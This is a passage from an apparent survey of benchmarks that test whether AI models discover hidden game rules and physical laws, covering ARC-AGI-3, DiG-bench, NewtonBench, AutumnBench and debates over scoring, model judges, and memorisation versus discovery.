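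## Games whose rules and goals are not stated

In ACED-REPAIR, the model has to find out why a system is failing, but it knows from the start that the output should go back up. Some tests withhold the goal too. They give the model a game with a few controls and no instructions, and it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, 25 of which are public. The other 110 are private, with 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

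Each game is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. A game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they rely on some basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

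*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public games, LS20. The player carries a symbol that has to match a target in shape and colour. Touching a marker rotates the symbol. Energy runs down, and yellow stations restore it, but each station works only once. The model has to discover all of this by playing, because it is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

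### Comparing a model's actions with a person's

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median. If the median person needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

A model that takes as many actions as the person scores 100%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. Taking ten times as many would score 1%, but the harness stops a model at five times the person's count. An unfinished level scores zero.

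Later levels count for more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose that in a six-level game, a model matches the person on the first four levels, takes twice as many actions on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21 = 54%.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 15/21 or 71% here, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others. The overall score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

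To set the human standard, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and a soft limit of 20 minutes. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some ordinary people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The median for a level also leaves out people who didn't complete it. On the other hand, people earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to use fewer.

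### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At the launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26%. The foundation's paper lists a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Zeng and colleagues have collected the official scores of later models on the private games used for testing them:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
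| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Opus 5 and Astra are the only models in this table whose training data extend past the benchmark's release, so they may have learned something from the public games. Because the scored games are private and mostly different from the public ones, this probably explains only a small part of the rise.

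With another harness, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

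| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level, including "none". If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, preserving the reasoning can't explain the whole gain, and keeping the earlier conversation must help too. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, $17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

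ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two setups. The Standard harness compares all companies' models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter tests how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score is the better measure of whether Astra can discover rules, because the people in the human tests could remember what they had worked out, and a model that discovers a rule and then loses it between moves has a record-keeping problem. The Standard score shows how well a model copes with losing information between moves, which is a different skill that also matters.

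Harnesses also made a large difference before the launch. On a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that harnesses built for particular games don't carry over to new ones, and it kept them off the official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these games, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

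### Astra's notes and action counts

Astra's notes under the Standard harness give some idea of what it had worked out. In a game whose coloured parts change length and rotate, it wrote a plan for changing the parts in order: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. It also recorded which cell to click for each operation. In another game, it noted the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything. Such notes describe the parts of a game and what each control does to them, rather than just listing moves that happened to work. But ARC Prize chose these examples, and it does not report comparing the notes with the games' actual rules.

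The action counts are stronger evidence. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The comparison with people is uneven because Astra had unlimited thinking time, but a player that relied on trial and error would have needed many more actions.

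### DiG-bench and the value of knowing the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games made from short strings of text, most of which fit on one line. The player enters a single character and sees how the string changes. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goals. Each level has a limited number of steps, and a player who runs out loses a life. Many games also have a creative mode, a separate area where the player can experiment without using up those steps. Extra steps within the limit don't lower the score, because Battleday and colleagues want players to run experiments that don't lead straight to the goal.

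In a game called P-21, the player learns on the second level that activating an object shown as *n* builds a bridge. On the third level, the bridge is too short to cross a barrier three characters wide, so the player switches to creative mode and tries things out. These experiments make no progress toward the goal, but the player finds that standing on a tilde (~) triples the length of the bridge. By this point it can no longer win the level, so it waits for the steps to run out and starts again. This time it carries the tilde to the barrier, stands on it, activates the *n* and crosses.

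Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard models found them. In runs between May and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, including 8 of the 20 in the two hardest tiers. GPT-5.5 won 18, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. For every game, at least one person won on a first attempt. Many of these players came from universities and puzzle communities, and some played for more than an hour without a break, so the result shows that people can solve the games but not how well an average person would do.

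To find out how much of the difficulty lay in discovery, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy. It won 69 games with the description and 18 without it, counting a game as won if any run succeeded. Averaged over its runs, its score without the description was only about 12 games, so the real gap may be wider. With the description, it hardly used creative mode. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels instead of two. Because the description gave both the rules and the goal, the test doesn't show which was harder to discover.

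Battleday and colleagues also ran models on the two hardest tiers in agentic harnesses, which add tools such as code execution. Opus 5 and the two other models that could be compared directly did no better than in the basic harness. This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results, because DiG-bench's basic harness already includes the change that helped Astra so much there. It preserves each model's reasoning where the provider allows it, and almost always shows the full history of the game.

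### Does ARC-AGI-3 measure perception?

Battleday and colleagues object that ARC-AGI-3 mixes discovery with visual perception. A model might do badly because it can't identify the objects on a large grid, even if it could work out how they behave. To test this, they rewrote five of the public games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level in all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost the same at 24 and 23.

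Battleday and colleagues call the result "a crude view", and the comparison changes several things at once. Some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial, so the text versions couldn't keep exactly the same logic and may be easier. The public games are also easier than the private ones on which Gemini scored 0.4%. The text versions ran in harnesses that keep the game's history, whereas the Standard harness keeps only the model's notes.

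There is also evidence against their explanation. The foundation argues that models could perceive the grids well enough, because the Duke harness took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a game without changing the images. That harness let the model run code, which may have helped it read the grid. Astra's result is clearer evidence, because its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same effort when it switched from one official harness to the other, and neither gives the model a code interpreter. Perception can't have been what held Astra back, though it may still have limited older models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

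### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write its understanding of a game as a program. Given the current state and an action, the program predicts what the player will see next. The model can then do three things with it:

- It replays every past move through the program and looks for wrong predictions. Each one is a counterexample that the next version has to explain.
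- It searches inside the program for a series of moves that leads to a goal, or to a situation that would test a doubtful rule. This uses no moves in the real game.
- It carries out the plan in the real game, where the harness compares each result with the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

The third level of a DiG-bench game called P-3 shows the process. The player has to find out which strings of the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* satisfy a hidden rule. It can test strings freely, and then takes a quiz in which every mistake costs a life. GPT-6 Astra, using Schema, made 12 tests:

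| Rule in the program at the time | Strings accepted | Strings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a | |
| Ends in *a* | | b, c, d, ab, ba |
| Starts and ends in *a* | aa, aba, ac | |
| More *a*'s than *b*'s | baa, cad | abba |

The rejection of "ba" refuted the first rule, and the acceptance of "ac" refuted the second. Astra then replaced its rule about positions with one about counts, checked it with three more strings, and answered all eight quiz questions correctly. In three runs with the basic harness at the same effort level, it got stuck on the third, fourth and fifth levels of this game.

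Over the 21 public DiG-bench games, Astra won the following numbers, averaged over three runs:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

In its best run with the Schema harness, at maximum effort, Astra won all 21 games. It can't have seen the games in training, because its training data end in April 2026 and the games came out in August. Schema made the most difference at medium effort. At maximum effort, Astra won most of the games without Schema, so its results there are due more to the model than to the harness.

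Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues tested Schema's parts by removing them one at a time and running Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full version scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check on each move lowered it most, to 52.4%. In one run without that check, the model treated LS20's energy stations as reusable. The result of the first move in a 43-move plan contradicted this, but the model carried out the whole plan and the player ran out of energy.

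### Knowing a rule and failing to use it

Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee efficient play. In a later level of LS20, a version of Schema without the planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves. That version still took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the full version, because the model had to work out its routes itself.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Haunted Inn, one of its 20 text games. The player assigns guests to rooms, and hidden taboos make some rooms unsafe for certain guests. Claude Opus 5 correctly noted that an actor can't stay next to a scholar and that guests with lanterns can't stay in rooms with mirrors. But it placed each guest without considering later ones, and no safe room was left for the last actor. In the next attempt, it set rooms aside for the guests who were hardest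 to place. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the better plan may not be the only reason.

Learn2Play Bench lets a model play each game five or ten times and learn from earlier attempts. Many of the rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion while hard work does not. On a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible score, Claude Opus 5.5's best attempts averaged 80 and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 76, with both models run in the same harness. Li and colleagues report that top human players did better, with 84, but this figure counts only the best of the 21 to 30 players in each game. Across all players, the average best attempt scored 44.

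A model can also stop exploring because it has learned a false rule. In a game about combining gems, Opus 5 failed once to combine two valuable gems and concluded that such gems should never be combined. Its planning was sound given that belief, but it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible.

The printed rules in OdysseyArena help to separate the two problems. They enabled the strongest models to solve Turn On Lights, and they helped almost as much in two of Xu and colleagues' other environments. GPT-5's success rate at repairing a software project rose from 63% to 97%, and its profit in a simulated stock market rose from 17% to 132%. The rules clearly didn't help in the fourth environment, Energy Dispatch, where the player runs a power grid for 120 days while the output of wind and solar plants follows hidden cycles of 15 to 25 days. With the rules, GPT-5's success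 rate fell from 23% to 13% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 30% to 17%, though with only 30 tasks these drops could be due to chance. The cycles shift by a random amount each time they repeat, so a player who knows the rules still has to adjust to conditions while balancing cost, demand and emissions. Without the rules, people succeeded in only 25% of attempts.

### What a win shows about understanding

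Apart from the easy opening levels, the foundation accepted an ARC-AGI-3 level only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 tries. But a player can still make some progress without understanding a game. In a 2025 competition on an early version of ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those. It completed 18 levels through broad exploration and scored 12.58%. The current scoring counts actions, so it would penalize such a player for the wasted ones.

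A player can also win with the wrong rule. In P-3, Astra settled on "more *a*'s than *b*'s". Another rule, "at least one *a*, and at least twice as many *a*'s as *b*'s", gives the same answers for all 12 strings Astra tested and all eight quiz questions, so a player who believed either rule would have passed the level with a perfect score. The two rules disagree about "aaabb", which Astra never tested and the quiz didn't include. Li and colleagues likewise note that a high score in their own games does not by itself establish that a player found every hidden rule.

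Partly correct rules can work too. Xu and colleagues describe a bulb that switches on only if a second bulb is on and a third is off. A model that switches on the first bulb right after the second may conclude that only the second bulb needs to be on. This rule works as long as the third bulb is off.

A win is more informative when a game has several levels, because each level sets a new goal under the same rules. The theorems about competent agents suggest why this matters, since they show that an agent's knowledge of its environment can be recovered from its success at many different goals. But a level tests only the rules needed to complete it. The player in P-21 could cross the barrier believing that the tilde triples only bridges, whether or not that is true.

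Correct predictions in a new situation are better evidence, and Schema records them. In one long run in a maze of 256 rooms, Astra learned after about 2,600 actions that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a different icy room, added the room's layout to its program without changing the rule, and planned a route of 38 actions. The program correctly predicted what the player would see after each action. However, these predictions cover only the moves that the model chose to make. AutumnBench, another test with hidden rules, lets players explore an environment freely and then tests what they learned with separate tasks.

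## What counts as having learned the law

GPT-6 Astra won its level of the letter game P-3 with one rule, but a different rule would have passed the same tests and quiz. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a model must do to show that it has learned a law, and benchmarks use four standards. The model may have to state a formula equivalent to the hidden one, predict data it hasn't seen, give an explanation that matches a rubric, or answer new questions by acting in a changed version of the environment. The same attempt can meet one standard and fail another.

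### Stating an equivalent formula

NewtonBench's main score is symbolic accuracy, the percentage of submitted laws that are mathematically equivalent to the hidden one. The strongest argument for this standard is that equivalent formulas agree everywhere, so a model that finds one can predict how the system behaves even at masses and distances far outside those it tested.

Zheng and colleagues accept laws with wrong constants, which are hard to determine precisely from data, but not laws with wrong exponents. A law that makes every force 10,000 times too large can therefore pass, while a law with a slightly wrong exponent fails even if its predictions are far better. This makes sense for testing whether a model identified how a law had been altered, but an engineer using the law would also need the right constant.

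An all-or-nothing mark also fails to show how close a model came. *PHYBench*, a set of 500 physics problems, gives partial credit using Expression Edit Distance, a measure based on the changes needed to turn one formula into another. But if the correct exponent were 1.5, a plain count of changes would penalize an answer of 2 no more than an answer of 1.49.

Some hidden mechanisms are networks rather than formulas. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) uses symbolic accuracy for physics and chemistry, but it scores networks by how much of the graph the model recovered.

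### How reliable a model judge is

The same law can be written in many ways, especially when models submit it as a computer program. Rule-based checkers can fail on complicated expressions, so Zheng and colleagues have a language model decide whether two formulas are equivalent. They tested four models on 120 pairs of equations that people had already labelled. Nemotron-nano-8b agreed with the human labels on 83% of the pairs, GPT-oss-20b on 91%, and GPT-4.1 and Nemotron-ultra-253b each on 98.3%.

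They chose Nemotron-ultra-253b, which agreed with people on 118 of 120 pairs. With only two errors, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. Agreement also varied with the instructions. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 93.3% of pairs when its instructions contained no worked examples, and on 98.3% when they contained seven.

GPT-4.1 made two errors as the judge. It rejected a correct formula because it did not identify exp(log *a* + *b*) as equal to *a* × exp(*b*). It also accepted a formula with a base-10 logarithm where the hidden law had a natural one. The second error is debatable, because the two logarithms differ only by a constant factor of about 2.3 and the test ignores constants.

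Errors at this rate would hardly change GPT-5's score of 76%. They could matter in the hardest setting, where some models score 0.7%, or one success in 144 attempts. Yu and colleagues used Gemini-4-Argon as their judge on NewtonBench, so the marking could also explain a small difference between their scores and the original ones.

Other researchers avoid model judges. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such judges make marking step-by-step physics solutions less reliable. It introduces a fully rule-based method for matching formulas, and reports that its framework agrees better with human experts. Evaluators could also check a model judge by fitting the constants in the submitted formula to the hidden law, then seeing whether any gap remains over a wide range of inputs.

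### Predicting unseen data

Evaluators can score a law by its predictions without using a judge or deciding what form the law should take, so they can score a formula, a program and a neural network in the same way. This approach also makes sense in principle, because if two laws gave the same result under every possible condition, no experiment could tell them apart, and it would be odd to call one of them wrong. The weakness is that evaluators can check only some of those conditions.

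Zheng and colleagues test each submitted law on 5,000 new cases and calculate the root mean squared logarithmic error:

RMSLE = √( (1/*N*) Σ [log(*ŷ*ᵢ + 1) − log(*y*ᵢ + 1)]² ),

where *y*ᵢ is the true value in case *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted value, and *N* is the number of cases left after they filter out extreme ones. A perfect law scores 0. The logarithms make the error depend on ratios, which is useful when quantities range over many orders of magnitude. Predicting 2,000 when the true value is 1,000 counts as an error of 0.69, and so does predicting two million instead of one million. GPT-5 averaged 0.25 and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.8. For large values, an error of 3.8 means being wrong by a factor of about 46.

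Adding 1 to each value avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but it also hides errors in small quantities. Predicting 0.002 when the true value is 0.001 counts as an error of only 0.001, although the prediction is twice what it should be.

### A good fit from the wrong law

In one of NewtonBench's worlds, the force between two masses varies as 1/*r*¹·⁵, where *r* is the distance. Suppose a model measures the force only between *r* = 1 and *r* = 2, and then submits

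0.414/*r* + 0.586/*r*².

With the constant and the masses set to 1, the two laws compare as follows:

| Distance *r* | True law | Rival | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 1.41 | 0.595 | 0.586 | −1.5% |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.203 | +6% |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.106 | +19% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.047 | +50% |

Between *r* = 1 and *r* = 2, the rival is never wrong by more than about 1.5%. If the readings had 5% noise, a few in that range would not reveal the error, but a single reading at *r* = 10 very probably would. The rival also describes the world differently, as two forces added together, one of which fades more slowly than the other, so a physicist who believed it might start looking for two causes.

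The test data and even the units affect whether the RMSLE reveals the mistake. At *r* = 10, the rival's 50% error counts as only 0.015, because both forces are far below 1. If the evaluators measured the same forces in units a thousand times smaller, the numbers would be a thousand times larger and the error would count as 0.39.

Good fit and the right formula also come apart in practice. Zheng and colleagues compared language models with two programs built for finding formulas in data. One was PySR. The other was LLM-SR, in which a language model proposes formulas and a fitting tool adjusts the numbers in them. These are the results for the speed of sound, with readings taken directly from the law:

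| Method | Laws recovered | RMSLE |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 36% | 0.00025 |
| LLM-SR with GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.00004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a code interpreter | 75% | 0.046 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 14% | 2.27 |

PySR's prediction error was about 180 times smaller than that of GPT-4.1-mini with code, yet PySR recovered half as many laws, so a good fit can overstate what a program has found. The judge first gave LLM-SR's formulas a score of zero because they contained stray terms and inexact numbers. LLM-SR reached 56% only after Zheng and colleagues rounded the numbers to four decimal places and simplified the formulas. Some of the rejected formulas evidently contained the right law, so strict marking may understate what such programs find.

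Evaluators can make prediction a harder test by choosing conditions unlike those the model has seen. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores the predicted outcomes of interventions held back from the model. In the example above, an evaluator could ask about *r* = 10 when all the model's data came from *r* between 1 and 2.

### Orbits predicted without the force law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what kept it in orbit. Newton's law of gravitation explained Kepler's ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

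Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model was small, with 109 million parameters, and its training data contained only the positions of suns and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

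Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalized when they gave it a little data about something new, a method they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state of a solar system, and the state determines what happens next. A network that had organized its knowledge around the state should treat two situations alike on a new task if their states are alike. The researchers made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the state, and trained a copy of the network on each. For two situations *a* and *b*, they measured how alike the answers were by

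*I*(*a*, *b*) = −average of [*m*(*a*) − *m*(*b*)]²,

where *m*(*a*) is the retrained network's answer for *a* and the average is over the tasks. They compared the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used PySR to find a formula for the forces it predicted. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. With the oracle's predictions, they got the correct law every time.

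Networks trained on the board game Othello nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. This suggests that the network had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. In CausaLab, GPT-5.2 similarly worked out the equation for the frequency but left out most of the graph.

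### What the orbit probe can't establish

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on task-specific rules of thumb. They may be right, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network predicts well. The probe is applied to the network only after further training on a small dataset. If the retrained network generalizes badly, it may never have represented the forces, or it may have represented them in a form that this training didn't use. The difference may not matter in practice, since people want a network whose knowledge carries over to new tasks, but it does matter for the claim that the network never learned the law.

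The force test may also have required information the network couldn't have inferred. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass barely affects the planet's orbit, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. A planet's mass can be inferred from how much its sun wobbles, but Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), and Vafa and colleagues rounded all positions to steps of about 0.014 units. They also left out the pull of planets on each other. In most of the simulated systems, the positions therefore probably contained little information about the planets' masses. The oracle received those masses directly, so its success doesn't show that the network could have succeeded.

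The five strange formulas also don't show that the network uses five such laws. PySR always returns some formula, and if it is given inaccurate predictions, it will fit the inaccuracies, which differ from sample to sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves "as if" it used a different law each time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the failure and investigates its cause, which it says is still unclear. It summarizes the earlier finding as gravitational forces failing to emerge in the network's internal representations. But Vafa and colleagues deliberately did not examine those representations, and tested only how the network behaved on new tasks.

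Even if these objections are right, predicting the orbits well is not evidence that the network learned the force law. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict these orbits, so a network could score almost perfectly without representing force. The experiment is also a limited guide to benchmarks in which language models run experiments, because this network only received observations and could not move a planet closer to its sun to see what changed.

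### Explaining the law in words

Some discoveries can't be expressed as a formula for the observed quantities. In the dark-matter world of DiscoverPhysics, the main discovery is that invisible particles exist, which a model can state directly in a sentence. Marking explanations also gives credit to a model that has understood the law but made a mistake in applying it, as GPT-5.5 did in the inverse-square world. This is the strongest argument for marking explanations, since that standard comes closest to what scientists mean by understanding.

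The main weakness of grading written explanations is that someone has to decide whether they are right. A rubric covers the answers its author expected, so it may miss a correct explanation in unfamiliar terms. An explanation that mentions several possible mechanisms may earn marks for the right one even if the model hasn't settled on it. Judges are also likely to be less reliable on prose than on algebra. The 98.3% agreement in NewtonBench was on a question with a definite answer. When a language model judged how strong the evidence was in ACED-QUERY, it agreed with a human on only about 85% of a small sample.

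An explanation may also have little to do with how the model makes its predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed failures in its own DiscoverPhysics attempts, and in five of those failures its program did not match its reasoning. To guard against this, DiscoverPhysics requires both accurate predictions and an explanation that satisfies its rubric. Conversely, models in ACED-REPAIR have fixed systems without correctly explaining what was wrong with them.

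### Answering new questions in a changed environment

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue for testing knowledge through action. In their example, a person who knows their kitchen can show it without writing down a theory of the kitchen, because they can tell when a covered pot will be done, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a meal. The researchers say that written explanations are too informal to mark automatically, and that fixed formats such as programs and graphs make it hard to compare different kinds of learner, including people.

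The WorldTest method has two phases. In the first, the learner explores an environment with no goal or score. It can reset the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to stop. In the second, it faces a task in an environment derived from the original one. It knows beforehand what type of task this will be, but not the particular question.

Formally, the first environment is a list of five things,

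*M* = ⟨*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*, *Ω*⟩.

*S* is the set of states the environment can be in, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of things the learner can observe. *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *Ω* gives the probability of each observation. The learner knows neither *T* nor *Ω* at the start. A procedure *τ* then turns this environment into a test:

*τ*(*M*, *ξ*) = (*M*′, *R*, *H*).

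Here *ξ* is the particular question, *M*′ is the derived environment, *R* is the scoring rule and *H* is the number of steps. In Turn On Lights, *ξ* could be a pattern of lit bulbs and a switch to disable. *M*′ would be the same bulbs without that switch, *R* would give a point for producing the pattern, and *H* might be ten. A learner that had only found one sequence of moves that lit every bulb would probably fail.

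The case for this standard is that the learner can't prepare for a single goal, evaluators can ask about things it never saw happen, such as whether a certain state is reachable, and scoring needs no judge. But a correct answer shows only that the learner knew enough to answer that question, so the standard is only as strong as the set of questions. A wrong answer doesn't show that the learner failed to learn the rules, because it can know them and still plan badly.

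### AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues put WorldTest into practice with AutumnBench, which has 43 environments drawn on small grids. Some resemble video games and others simulate things like growing plants or building sandcastles. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. Each environment comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the learner watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and picks the right final picture from six options.
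- In change detection, one rule changes partway through, and the learner has to say when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- In planning, the learner has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

The researchers tested 517 people recruited online and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People scored close to the maximum and did better than all five models in every environment and on every type of task. The models often failed. The wording of the instructions affected their scores, but the gap stayed large with every version the researchers tried.

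However, the human score overstates how well people typically did. About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores because, they argue, many online participants make little effort. On a task marked right or wrong, the human score is therefore perfect if about five of the 20 succeed. If 20 people guessed at random among six pictures, at least five would be right 23% of the time. Each model had only one attempt per problem. The gap between people and models may well be real, but it was measured by comparing a strong human performance with an ordinary model performance.

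The models also explored differently from people. Resetting an environment lets a learner make a controlled comparison by starting from the same state, repeating the same moves and changing one thing. People reset at least once in all 43 environments, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of them and the other models never reset in three to eight. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. On a scale where 1 means the same moves in the same order, people averaged 0.64 and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36.

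Warrier and colleagues also report that resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of any model's. That comparison is harder to interpret because each distinct action is counted once. Resetting ten times counts the same as resetting once, and clicking on many different cells lowers the share of resets and waits. People also played against a running clock, which recorded a wait whenever they did nothing, while the models had unlimited time between moves.

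A second difference was that, in masked-frame tasks, models sometimes recognized that new observations contradicted a rule they had inferred while exploring, but used the rule anyway. Warrier and colleagues base this finding on the models' written reasoning. They suggest that poor experiments and a failure to revise beliefs account for much of the gap, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that more resets would raise a model's score. Requiring models to reset and repeat their moves could test this.

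All five models are now old, so anyone citing the gap should first check results for newer ones. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows how quickly such a gap can close.

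## Separating discovery from recall

All four standards measure whether a model's answer is right, but not where the answer came from. A model trained on texts about gravitation can state the law, use it to predict orbits and explain it without learning anything from its experiments. Evaluators can guard against this by altering the law, hiding names that reveal it, asking for the law before showing any data, or keeping the tasks private.

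### Causal parrots

A language model could answer causal questions by repeating conclusions other people have drawn, without working anything out. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that air gets colder with altitude. Someone could establish this from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, but a language model can get it from Wikipedia.

Observation alone often can't determine what causes what. A language model only observes text during training, but that text includes other people's causal conclusions. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation alone can't show whether handing out chocolate would produce more laureates. But if someone has written that wealth explains both, a model only has to repeat that answer. Zečević and colleagues call the source of such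 text a meta structural causal model, meaning one whose observational data contain answers to questions about interventions in another system.

They conjecture that language models give right causal answers only when the facts were in their training data and repeating them reduced the training error. To prove this, they would have to find the source of those facts and show that repeating them was the best strategy in training. They consider both steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only how often models answer correctly.

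Recall is hard to rule out. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly answered all 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", while GPT-3 answered 45% correctly. But an earlier version of the paper reporting this result included some of the experiments and was online before GPT-4 was trained, so GPT-4 may have seen the questions.

Taken literally, the conjecture is too strong. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about made-up things, such as a "Quab", whose effects are not described in any article. CausaLab generates a new graph for every attempt, yet GPT-5.2 recovered its four-variable graphs almost perfectly. But a right answer is still weak evidence of inference when the answer is already in print. Other researchers had reported high accuracy on a set of 108 cause-and-effect pairs, including altitude and temperature, but Zečević and colleagues point out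 that the models were given only the names of the variables and none of the measurements.

### Rebuilding well-known causal graphs from memory

Models can remember whole graphs as well as single facts. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested this on graphs from BNLearn, a public collection that researchers often use to test causal discovery. They gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a dataset, sometimes with part of its graph, and asked for the rest. The table shows the F1 scores when the model received no part of the answer:

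| Graph | Listing the variables, given only the dataset's name | Drawing the arrows, given the name and the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Four graphs from newer papers | 0 | 0 |

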